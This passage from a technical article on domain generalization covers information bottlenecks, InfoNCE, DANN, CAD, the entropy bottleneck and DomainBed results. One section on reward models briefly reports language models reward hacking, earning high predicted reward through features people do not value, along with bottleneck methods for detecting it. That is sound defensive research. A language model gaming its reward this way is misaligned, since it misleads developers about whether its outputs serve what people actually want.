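| Identity | $1.00 - 1.00\lambda$ | $1.97 - 1.00\lambda$ |
| Object | $1.00 - 0.03\lambda$ | $1.00 - 0.03\lambda$ |
| Crossed | 0 | 0.97 |

With captions, the object encoder scores best for any positive $\lambda$ up to about 34. With crops, tuning $\lambda$ cannot make up for the wrong augmentation, because the object encoder never scores best alone. The identity encoder scores best when $\lambda$ is below 1, the crossed encoder when it is above 1, and all three tie at 1.

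Even with captions, a large $\lambda$ does harm. Suppose an encoder sends a random third of the cat photos and a random third of the dog sketches to an extra code, and otherwise works like the object encoder. Each code is equally common in both domains, so the penalty is zero, while $I[A;Z]$ falls to 0.8 bits. This encoder scores higher than the object encoder once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7, and a version that diverts fewer pictures scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.8. A learner trained on photographs would predict "cat" for the extra code, which contains only dogs on the target, so the target risk rises from 0.10 to 0.26.

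### InfoNCE: matching captions to images

For the first term, Ruan and colleagues use InfoNCE, the standard loss of contrastive learning. It turns the estimation of mutual information into a multiple-choice test. Given the code of an image, a scoring function $s$, called the critic, has to find the image's own caption among $n+1$ candidates. The other $n$ are captions of randomly drawn images. The resulting bound is

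$$I[A;Z] \;\ge\; \log(n+1) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp s(A,Z)}{\sum_{A'} \exp s(A',Z)}\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof that this is a true lower bound, where the original derivation had relied on an approximation.

A critic that scores every candidate equally assigns the right one probability $1/(n+1)$, which makes the right-hand side zero. A perfect critic makes the second term zero, so the right-hand side cannot exceed $\log(n+1)$. With 255 unrelated captions, the bound is at most 8 bits, however much information the code carries. Once an encoder can reliably pick the right caption out of a batch, the loss does little to make it learn details that only help distinguish very similar captions.

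The bound also underestimates the information when the true value is at or below the ceiling. With the captions "a cat" and "a dog", the object code carries 1 bit about the caption. With one unrelated caption in the test, the ceiling is also 1 bit, but half the time the two candidate captions are identical and the critic can do no better than chance, so the bound reaches at most 0.5 bits. This maximum rises to 0.92 bits with nine unrelated captions and to 0.99 with 99.

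In general, the shortfall under the best critic is a KL divergence. It compares a list that hides the true caption at a random position with a list made up entirely of unrelated captions. As the list gets longer, one true caption changes its distribution less and less, but the divergence is positive for any finite list unless the code is useless. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude from this that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. (They also print a sharper ceiling, which is too low. For 1 bit and two candidates it gives 0.415 bits, less than the 0.5 in the caption example.)

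Their remedy adds "none of the candidates belongs to the code" as a possible answer to the test. This removes an arbitrary factor from the critic's scores and makes the estimates much more accurate. But it did not improve performance on downstream tasks, which suggests that a good code does not depend on an accurate estimate.

In a loss with two terms, though, the shortfall changes the balance between them. With one unrelated caption, the reward for the object code is half what it should be while the penalty is unchanged, so the penalty's effective weight is $2\lambda$.

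### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced DANN, the oldest penalty considered here and the method used in the earlier tests with handwritten digits. DANN places a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier, the network that predicts the domain. This layer passes codes forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients that come back by −1, so the same training step improves the classifier and changes the encoder to make the classifier worse. Training aims for a saddle point, where neither network can improve its own objective by changing alone.

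Let $q(D \mid Z)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true domain. Its log-loss is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so

$$I[Z;D] = H[D] - H[D \mid Z] \;\ge\; H[D] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(D \mid Z)\big].$$

The encoder is supposed to make the left-hand side small, but training reduces the right-hand side, which is only a lower bound, so the left-hand side can stay large.

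The identity encoder shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the right domain a probability of 0.9 for each of the four codes, so its log-loss is 0.15 bits. If the encoder swaps the photographs' codes with the sketches', the log-loss rises to 3.32 bits. The lower bound drops from 0.85 to −2.32 bits, but $I[Z;D]$ is still 1 bit because the codes still determine the domain. The classifier can relearn the codes, and the encoder can then swap them back.

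If the classifier is always the best possible one for the current encoder, the two sides of the bound are equal and the problem disappears. In practice, though, the classifier is a network of limited size that trains at the same time as the encoder. Ruan and colleagues say they designed another penalty because the bound is on the wrong side and adversarial training is unstable.

### The contrastive adversarial domain bottleneck

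Their alternative, the contrastive adversarial domain bottleneck (CAD), has no separate domain classifier. It builds one from the other images in the batch. A code's probability of coming from a domain is an average over the inputs that could have produced it:

$$p(D \mid Z) = \sum_{x} p(x \mid Z)\,p(D \mid x).$$

CAD estimates $p(x \mid Z)$ by similarity. If $e$ is the encoder and $X'$ an image in the batch, its estimated probability is

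$$q(X' \mid Z) = \frac{\exp\big(e(X')^\top Z\big)}{\sum_{X''} \exp\big(e(X'')^\top Z\big)}.$$

For $p(D \mid x)$ it takes the recorded domain of each image. The estimated probability that a code comes from its own domain is thus the share of total similarity that belongs to images from that domain. One training step works as follows:

1. Take an image $X$ from domain $D$, compute its code $Z = e(X)$ and draw an augmentation $A$, such as its caption.
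2. Draw $n$ other images with their domains and augmentations.
3. Compute the augmentation loss, which is minus the log of the critic's softmax probability for $A$ among all $n+1$ augmentations.
4. Compute $\exp(e(X')^\top Z)$ for each of the $n$ other images.
5. Add up these values for the images from domains other than $D$, and divide by the total for all $n$ images. The support loss is minus the log of this share.
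6. Add the augmentation loss and $\lambda$ times the support loss, and update the encoder and the critic by gradient descent.

In a full batch, every image takes a turn as $X$ while the rest serve as the comparison.

CAD doesn't need to train two networks against each other, but it still gives a lower bound on $I[Z;D]$, as does any substitute for the true $p(D \mid Z)$, including one built from similarities. Ruan and colleagues describe their bound as tight with enough samples, but tightness also requires the inner products to reflect the true probabilities. They call the use of a small batch and of recorded domains "crude approximations".

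The support loss also differs from its derivation, which leads to minimising $\log p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of the image's own domain. The gradient of $\log p$ explodes as $p$ approaches zero, and training became numerically unstable. Ruan and colleagues therefore minimise $-\log(1-p)$, the loss in step 5.

### A worked step, and what happens beyond parity

Suppose $X$ is a photograph, and the batch contains two other photographs and two sketches. The table gives the support loss, computed with natural logarithms, for three sets of exponentiated similarities.

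| Similarity to photographs | Similarity to sketches | Share of the sketches | Support loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2/10 | 1.61 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 5/10 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 8/10 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the image's code is among those of the photographs. In the second, it is equally close to both domains, as support match requires. But the loss is even lower in the third row, so a single image's loss can be reduced further by moving its code closer to the other domain than to its own.

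This reward is limited, because $-\log(1-p)$ cannot fall below zero, whereas $\log p$ has no lower limit. More importantly, what one image gains another tends to lose. Suppose the estimated probabilities are accurate and a fraction $p$ of the images with a certain code are photographs. The average support loss for that code is

$$-p\log(1-p) - (1-p)\log p,$$

which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.75 at 0.6 and 2.08 at 0.9. A code cannot be typical of sketches when it comes from photographs and typical of photographs when it comes from sketches, so parity is the best available outcome. The same function is convex, which means that varying $p$ between codes of the same group only raises the average. Ruan and colleagues write that $\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$ have the same optima. With accurate probabilities, this is true of the constrained problem, although the two losses trade off differently against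 the first term.

The probabilities need not be accurate, since they come from the codes' inner products. Some protection remains because similarity is mutual. Suppose all photographs have the code vector $u$, all sketches have $v$, and a large batch contains equal numbers of each. The average support loss is then

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\,u\cdot u-u\cdot v}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\,v\cdot v-u\cdot v}\big) \;\ge\; \log\big(1+e^{\,\|u-v\|^2/2}\big) \;\ge\; \log 2.$$

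The average loss reaches parity, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, only when $u = v$. If $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, for example, the loss is 0.31 for the photographs, which is below parity, but 2.13 for the sketches, and the average is 1.22. This argument does not rule out an average below parity when codes vary within a domain or the batch is small.

The support loss under perfect mixing also depends on the number of domains. Ruan and colleagues trained one network on all four styles of PACS, with 48 images of each style per batch. Each image then shares the batch with 47 others from its own style and 144 from the other three, so perfect mixing gives a support loss of $-\log(144/191) \approx 0.28$.

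### Comparing only images with the same label

CAD's penalty is slightly positive even for the object encoder, because cats are more common among the photographs. When labels are available, conditional CAD avoids this by comparing each image only with images that have the same label. Steps 4 and 5 then compare a cat photo only with other cat photos and with cat sketches. The target quantity is $I[Z;D \mid Y]$ instead of $I[Z;D]$.

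If labels are certain and the augmentation reveals exactly the label, then $Y$ and the group $M(X)$ coincide, and the lowest possible penalty is zero for any mix of classes. The conditional version also penalizes the crossed encoder, which plain CAD favours. This encoder gives cat photographs one code and cat sketches another, so its code reveals the domain completely once the label is known. The conditional version requires labels from both domains.

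With noisy labels, the distribution of the object encoder's codes for each label differs slightly between domains, so even this encoder receives a small penalty.

Labels can also serve as the augmentation, by pairing each image with another of the same label from any domain. A batch then usually contains several correct answers to the matching test, and the loss can either add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm or average their logarithms. The second form is lowest only when all the correct answers score equally, so minimizing it may by itself pull images from different domains together. Ruan and colleagues chose the first form, although it performed slightly worse in early tests, so that this implicit bottleneck would not obscure the effect of the bottleneck they had added.

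### The entropy bottleneck

Large collections of captioned images rarely record a domain for each image, so neither DANN nor CAD applies to them. The entropy bottleneck needs no such record. It penalises all the information in the code:

$$B = H[Z] = I[Z;X] = I[Z;D] + I[Z;X \mid D].$$

The second equality holds for a deterministic encoder. The penalty includes all the information CAD is meant to remove, plus any information the code carries about the input within its domain. Among codes that keep all the information about the caption, the lowest entropy is $H[M(X)]$, which an encoder reaches by giving each group exactly one code. If the augmentation is domain-agnostic, the supports then match.

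The next table compares the penalties, in bits, for the four encoders, conditioning on the group. The group is the same as the label when labels are certain.

| Encoder | $I[Z;D]$ | $I[Z;D \mid M(X)]$ | $H[Z]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Object | 0.03 | 0 | 1.00 |

To estimate the entropy, a learned distribution $q(Z)$ assigns a probability to each code, and the penalty for a code is $-\log q(Z)$. Common codes are cheap and rare ones expensive. The average is never lower than the true entropy:

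$$H[Z] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z)].$$

Unlike DANN's bound, this one is an upper bound, so minimizing it limits the entropy. The gap between the bound and the entropy is the KL divergence between the true distribution of codes and $q$. Poole and colleagues describe the general version for random encoders, which works because the encoder's distribution $p(z \mid x)$ is known. The entropy version requires discrete codes, such as rounded numbers, but rounding has no useful gradient, so Ruan and colleagues add uniform noise to the codes during training instead of rounding them.

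### How large the weight can be

Ruan and colleagues state that their entropy loss recovers the optimal encoder for any $\lambda > 1$, given unlimited samples and unrestricted networks. This cannot be right for the loss as they write it. The caption depends on the code only through the image, so by the data processing inequality $I[A;Z] \le I[X;Z] \le H[Z]$, and therefore

$$-I[A;Z] + \lambda H[Z] \;\ge\; (\lambda-1)\,H[Z].$$

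When $\lambda > 1$, the right-hand side is positive for every code that varies at all. A constant code scores zero and wins.

The likely source of the slip is a change of convention. For this claim they cite *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, which combines the same two ingredients to compress images but puts its weight $\beta$ on the prediction loss:

$$I[X;Z] + \beta\,R[M(X) \mid Z].$$

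There, the code keeps the whole group when $\beta > 1$ and nothing when $\beta < 1$. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ moves the weight to the other term, so $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and the condition for keeping the whole group becomes $\lambda < 1$. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, put the weight on the compression term, as Ruan and colleagues do, and find the same limit. If the input determines the label, every weight strictly between 0 and 1 selects the code that records only the label. In their test on MNIST, the code collapsed to a constant at a weight of about 0.45 instead of 1, probably because of approximations in training.

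Unreliable captions lower the limit further. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and the caption names the right animal 90% of the time. A code for the animal has an entropy of 1 bit but carries only

$$1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

about the caption, where $H(0.1)$ is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. The code is worth having only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.53, although it contains everything a perfect classifier of animals would need.

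Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, observed such a threshold with real networks. They trained a bottleneck classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 and 1 after flipping 20% of the labels. Their weight $\beta$ multiplies the prediction term, and accuracy was no better than guessing when $\beta$ was below 3.25, which corresponds to $\lambda$ above about 0.31. Their formula, which allows random codes, guarantees that an informative code beats a constant one for any $\lambda$ below 0.36 in this case, so the network failed at some values of $\lambda$ where an informative code would still have been better. With heavier label noise, the transition came at a $\beta$ as high as 500, or a $\lambda$ of 0.002.

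These thresholds also apply to each detail of a picture separately. In the earlier example of poodles and terriers, suppose that 1% of poodle captions say "poodle". If the breeds are equally common, recording the breed takes 1 bit per dog and adds about 0.005 bits of information about the caption. The entropy bottleneck therefore merges the breeds unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.005. If 1% of sketch captions mention the medium, the bottleneck treats the medium almost exactly the same way, so no weight removes the medium and keeps the breed. The entropy penalty does not depend on whether a detail is useful or harmful. CAD's penalty can remove the medium and keep the breed, because recording the breed does not increase the penalty if both breeds are equally common in every domain.

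$\lambda$ can therefore be too small or too large. With ideal captions and exact information terms, an arbitrarily small positive weight is enough in theory, since it only has to choose between equally informative codes. If captions sometimes name the medium, the weight must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of encoding that information. If it is too large, the encoder starts to discard information about the task. On PACS, Ruan and colleagues found that worst-case target performance improved as $\lambda$ increased to about 100, where source performance began to fall. Such a large weight did no harm, possibly because they used conditional CAD whenever labels were available, and an ideal code incurs no conditional penalty.

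### Bottlenecks in reward models

The same idea has been applied to training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The second step changes the distribution of responses, and some new responses score well because of features that people do not value, a problem called reward hacking. *InfoRM* (2024) added an information bottleneck to the reward model to reduce this problem. In a later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the encoder is meant to keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest, with a weight $\beta$ setting the balance. Like the entropy bottleneck, this needs no domain labels. The 2025 paper also measured how far each response's code lay from the codes of responses generated before the second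 step. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much farther from those codes than normal responses did, and they formed a separate cluster. The two kinds of response still had different codes, so support match failed, but the distance between them can help developers detect the failure.

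## Tests on PACS and DomainBed

The guarantee covers the worst predictor among those with the lowest source risk. Ordinary training may never produce that predictor, so an ordinary accuracy test provides little evidence about the theorem. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested their encoders on PACS with a learner designed to search for the worst predictor, and then with an ordinary learner.

### A learner that looks for the worst predictor

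To remove sampling error, they treated the PACS pictures as the entire population and set none aside for testing. The average loss on all the sketches, for example, is then the exact risk on the sketch domain. The experiment had three steps:

1. The representor trains a ResNet-18 on labelled pictures from all four styles, with or without a domain bottleneck, and freezes it.
2. For each pair of source and target styles, the learner fits a linear classifier to the source pictures with their correct labels and the target pictures with random wrong labels. Each target picture has a weight of only 0.00001.
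3. The score is the average log-likelihood of the correct target labels, which is the log-loss with a minus sign. A perfect score is 0.

Because the weight is tiny, the wrong labels affect the classifier only where the source data leave its answer open. If a sketch shares its code with photographs of the same class, learning the wrong answer would raise the loss on the photographs far more than it would lower the loss on the sketch. The classifier can learn the wrong answer without raising the source loss if the sketch has its own code. Ruan and colleagues tried a range of weights to find one that hurt target performance most while keeping the source loss near zero. They used the same weight for every encoder, so the scores only approximate each encoder's true worst case.

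Both CAD and the entropy bottleneck greatly improved the worst-case target score, bringing it much closer to the source score of about 0. The entropy bottleneck was more sensitive to its weight $\lambda$. With contrastive training and a small $\lambda$, it did worse than no bottleneck, because making the codes discrete hurt performance somewhat by itself. Most of the later experiments use CAD partly for this reason.

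The researchers then trained the encoder with CAD on three styles and used the fourth as the target. The worst-case score fell to −4.2, from −0.8 with all four styles. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 1.5% and 45%, respectively, for the correct class. The learner did worse than a classifier that gives all seven classes the same probability, which would score −1.95.

The result fits the proposition that a representor needs knowledge of the target. But training the encoder on all four styles used the target's labels as well as its pictures, which would help with any objective. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from matching the supports.

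The choice of augmentation mattered about as much as the theory predicts. Pairing each picture with another of the same class worked well when the partner could come from any style or always came from the paintings. It worked very badly when the partner always had the same style as the picture, and so did ordinary crops with altered colours. Drawing 10% of pairs from any style and 90% from the same style also worked very well, although this mixture does not meet the exact definition of a domain-agnostic augmentation.

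### The same tests with an ordinary learner

In the more realistic version, Ruan and colleagues set aside a fifth of each style for validation and started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The learner fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes with a wide margin. The table gives average accuracy on the target styles.

| Encoder training | Target accuracy (%) |
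|---|---|
| Labels, no bottleneck | 95.9 ± 0.5 |
| Labels and CAD | 96.7 ± 0.2 |
| Labels and CAD, target style withheld | 82.6 ± 0.5 |
| Same-class pairs from any style, and CAD | 96.7 ± 0.4 |
| Same-class pairs from the same style, and CAD | 96.2 ± 0.7 |
| Crops with altered colours, and CAD | 61.7 ± 0.8 |

CAD adds 0.8 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the two figures. Withholding the target style lowers the score by 14.1 points. The table has no matching run without CAD, so it does not show whether the bottleneck helps on a style the encoder was not trained on.

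Same-style pairs did very badly with the worst-case learner, but here they lowered accuracy by only half a point. The two results are consistent because the theorem allows every source risk minimiser, and Ruan and colleagues note that a wide-margin classifier may be close to the best of them. The drop was larger on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, where same-style pairs reached 77.5%, compared with 84.7% for pairs from any domain.

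Part of the loss with crops is unrelated to the shift, since accuracy on the PACS source domains was also lower with crops (90.1%) than with same-class pairs (96.9%). VLCS gives a cleaner comparison because the source accuracies were closer, at 84.6% with crops and 86.6% with same-class pairs, while the target accuracies were 57.5% and 84.7%. However, the same-class pairs rely on labels from every domain, while the crops use no labels.

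### DomainBed

DomainBed is the standard test of how well a method copes with a new domain, which cannot be measured if the encoder has already trained on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* because published methods had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters. It contains two sets of MNIST digits, one rotated and one coloured, and five sets of real images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give their sizes in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*.

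| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

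Each domain serves once as the target while the method trains on the others, and the score is the average accuracy over the targets. For each method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They argue that choosing among the 20 settings is itself a learning problem, because it requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. A method that doesn't say how to choose is therefore incomplete. They compared three rules:

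- Source validation selection takes the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation lets each source domain in turn stand in for the target.
- Oracle selection takes the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out target data. They allow one look per setting, at the end of training.

The next table gives averages over all seven datasets, and separate results for coloured MNIST.

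| Selection rule | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, coloured MNIST | IRM, coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM by more than one point on average under any model-selection rule. CORAL and MMD, the best of them, both align the codes of different domains. DANN scored 0.6 points below ERM when models were selected by source validation.

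ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They add that the same changes might also improve rival methods, so the result does not refute the earlier work. But it suggests that some of the reported gains came from comparisons with a weak version of ERM.

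Coloured MNIST shows how much model selection can matter. IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points with oracle selection, but not at all with source validation, even though both selection rules choose from the same 20 trained networks. Some of IRM's networks therefore relied less on colour, but source validation did not select them because relying on colour raises accuracy on the source data.

### CLIP and CAD on DomainBed

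Ruan and colleagues used the five sets of real images. They froze CLIP and trained a small network on top of it on the source domains, using the labels and the conditional version of CAD. They then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting codes. "Small CLIP" is a ResNet-50 and "large CLIP" is a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The last row shows large CLIP with CAD when the training set also includes the labelled target data, and Ruan and colleagues treat this as an approximately optimal representation.

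The scores for each dataset use oracle selection. The last two columns are averages over the five datasets, under oracle selection and under source validation.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean, oracle | Mean, source validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| CAD, ResNet-50 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
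| Small CLIP alone | 81.1 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Small CLIP, tuned without CAD | 81.3 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 36.4 | 46.8 | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Small CLIP, tuned with CAD | 82.3 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 63.5 |
| Large CLIP alone | 80.7 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Large CLIP, tuned with CAD | 81.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 70.2 | 68.6 |
| Approximate optimum | 86.8 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 82.7 | – |

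Without CLIP, CAD is only half a point better than ERM on DomainBed, and CORAL does equally well, with an average of 65.6. For this run Ruan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, which probably left the penalty almost no influence. The run therefore gives little evidence of how a strong bottleneck would affect an ordinary network.

In 2022, CLIP with CAD had the best scores on four of the five datasets. Most of the improvement came from CLIP itself. Small CLIP alone beat ERM by 3.5 to 6.4 points on every dataset except TerraIncognita, and moving from small to large CLIP raised the average by another 4.9 points. With small CLIP, tuning with CAD scored about one point higher than tuning without it. No such comparison exists for large CLIP, so its 1.4-point gain from tuning with CAD could come from the tuning, CAD or both.

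The exception is TerraIncognita, where small CLIP with CAD scores 36.2%, almost 17 points below ERM. Its average lead over ERM is 5.8 points on the other four datasets but only 1.2 points on all five. Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained few pictures from wildlife cameras. The frozen codes still contained the necessary information, because the same kind of small network reached 76.5% once it could train on labelled target pictures. As in the earlier tests with handwritten digits, the codes separated the classes, and the failure came from applying source predictions to the target.

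### May one choose settings with target data?

The gain from CAD depends on oracle selection. With source validation, small CLIP with CAD averages 63.5%, compared with 63.4% after tuning without CAD and 63.9% with no tuning. For large CLIP, CAD adds 0.4 points, most of it on DomainNet, where the standard errors are more than one point.

Ruan and colleagues report both sets of results and defend oracle selection. Their theory shows that finding an optimal encoder requires some information about the target, and oracle selection provides a little. Source validation relies on source and target accuracy rising together. They found that it tended to select networks that had overfitted the source domains, that it reduced the effect of the bottleneck, and that it gave more variable results.

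Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle results but do not consider them a valid way to benchmark, because the method has had access to the target. A developer with enough labelled target pictures to compare ten settings could also train on some of them. Training on the full target data, the extreme case, gives an average gain of 12.5 points (last row of the table).

Oracle selection also favours methods whose accuracy varies more between settings, even when every method uses it. Suppose two methods both average 65% on the target, with standard deviations across settings of one point for the first and two points for the second. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of ten settings will be about 1.5 points above average for the first method and 3.1 for the second. The second method then looks better, although a developer without target labels would do equally well with either. Untuned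 CLIP has no such settings to choose from, so its comparison with tuned versions is especially uneven.

The theoretical argument correctly explains why no selection rule can be safe for every target, but it does not justify reporting accuracy that a developer without target labels could not expect. Source validation is a better guide to the accuracy such a developer could expect, and papers from 2026, such as *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, use it.

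Even this does not keep the target entirely unseen. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls domain generalization benchmarking contradictory because researchers repeatedly look at the same target domains while developing their methods. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can also use target results to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins.

Their remedy is to test each trained network on several target domains, since one setting is less likely to suit all of them by luck. They measured the advantage of oracle selection over source validation on NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds. In one group of three target domains, the advantage was 1.26 points when each domain had its own setting and 0.72 when all three shared one. In the other group, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

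### What the pretraining contributes

Yu and colleagues also question the usual practice of starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They compared training a linear classifier on the frozen network with fine-tuning the whole network. The frozen network relies more on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned one relies more on the source domains. On OfficeHome, the frozen network was more accurate, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On the PACS sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, it was far less accurate, at 45.9% against 77.1%.

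When they instead started from a network trained on ImageNet without labels, fine-tuning was better on OfficeHome too, at 57.3% against 43.4%. They conclude that good scores with the usual starting point can reflect what the network had already learned about the target. They also mention another possible reason for the frozen network's advantage, which is that fine-tuning can distort codes that were already good enough for the target.

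They reran ten methods with self-supervised networks, and on the two largest datasets they held out two domains at a time. The table shows averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are forms of contrastive pretraining.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, accuracy (%) | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
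| CORAL, difference from ERM | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Fishr, difference from ERM | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| IRM, difference from ERM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD, difference from ERM | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
| SWAD, difference from ERM | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |

CORAL, Fishr, IRM and MMD all seek some kind of invariance across domains. How much they help depends heavily on the network, and with the strongest one their effect ranges from no gain to a serious drop in performance. SWAD came first each time. It looks for flat minima, which are solutions whose loss hardly changes when the network's weights change a little, and does not compare domains.

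The protocol of Yu and colleagues is meant to measure how much a method learns from the source domains. They do not recommend weaker pretraining for real applications, where someone who wants the highest target accuracy should use the strongest network available.

### Whether the datasets test the right kind of shift

If methods that remove unstable features do no better than ERM, the reason may be that using such features does not lower a classifier's target accuracy on these datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is true of most popular benchmarks. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which, across many models, those with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher target accuracy.

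Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while the background agrees with the label in 90% of the source pictures. A classifier that uses only the background is then more accurate on the source than one that uses only shape. Whether it is also more accurate on the target depends on how much the link between background and label changes.

| Background agrees with the label in | Background classifier, target | Shape classifier, target |
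|---|---|---|
| 80% of target pictures | 80% | 75% |
| 10% of target pictures | 10% | 75% |

In the first case, the classifier with higher source accuracy also has higher target accuracy, and a method that removes the background appears to do harm. Removing the background improves target accuracy only in the second case. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions for a dataset to reveal reliance on unstable features, and show that source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive relation when those conditions hold. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits leading datasets and finds that most still show this relation. It recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that sharply change the links between unstable features and labels.

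Others take the same pattern as a sign that such harmful changes are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reply that the average over a whole target can conceal them. Suppose three models have source accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They score 60%, 70% and 80% on four fifths of the target, and 50%, 40% and 30% on the rest. Their overall target scores are 58%, 64% and 70%, which rise with source accuracy even though the model with the highest source accuracy does worst on a fifth of the pictures.

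Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches widely used benchmarks for such subsets, which in some cases made up more than half of the target data. A search designed to find a negative relation will tend to find one somewhere, so finding a subset is weak evidence on its own. The pictures in the subsets also have recognisable content in common, which is stronger evidence.

DomainBed mostly tests changes of style, place or collection. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark built around misleading backgrounds, describes coloured MNIST as the only DomainBed dataset with explicit misleading correlations. The style changes are closer to the setting of Ruan and colleagues, where a predictor can fail on codes that never occur on the source. But if source and target accuracy rise together, ordinary training probably seldom picks a very bad predictor for those codes. A bottleneck would then have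 little to correct, which is consistent with the small gains on PACS with an ordinary learner.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers another reason why invariance methods do better on coloured MNIST. Colour is a simple feature whose link with the label changes strongly between domains, so a method can identify it from limited data. Style differences in DomainBed are subtle and involve many features. Even with colour, IRM's advantage over ERM shrank with more data. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% on the new domain and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000, they reached 91.0% and 90.0%.

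Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect and label a few. They suggest more realistic tasks, such as classifying medical images from different hospitals. They also ask whether anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons.

### Invariance penalties on current networks

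Penalties that align the source domains with one another add little to a strong pretrained network, as the scores with the vision transformer and with CLIP under source validation show. In the PACS test of Nguyen and colleagues, aligning all domains hurt performance. The network often matters more than the method. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) found that transformer-based networks generalised better than older ones on graph data under covariate shift, even without a specialised method.

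Some newer methods have larger reported gains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces SaCRL, which beat recent competing methods by more than 2 points on PACS, 4 on VLCS and 3 on OfficeHome. The gain disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a whole ResNet-18 and tested it on the PACS photographs, where SaCRL reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The photographs are the easiest PACS target for a network trained on ImageNet, so this test does not show how fine-tuning would affect the gains on sketches or VLCS.

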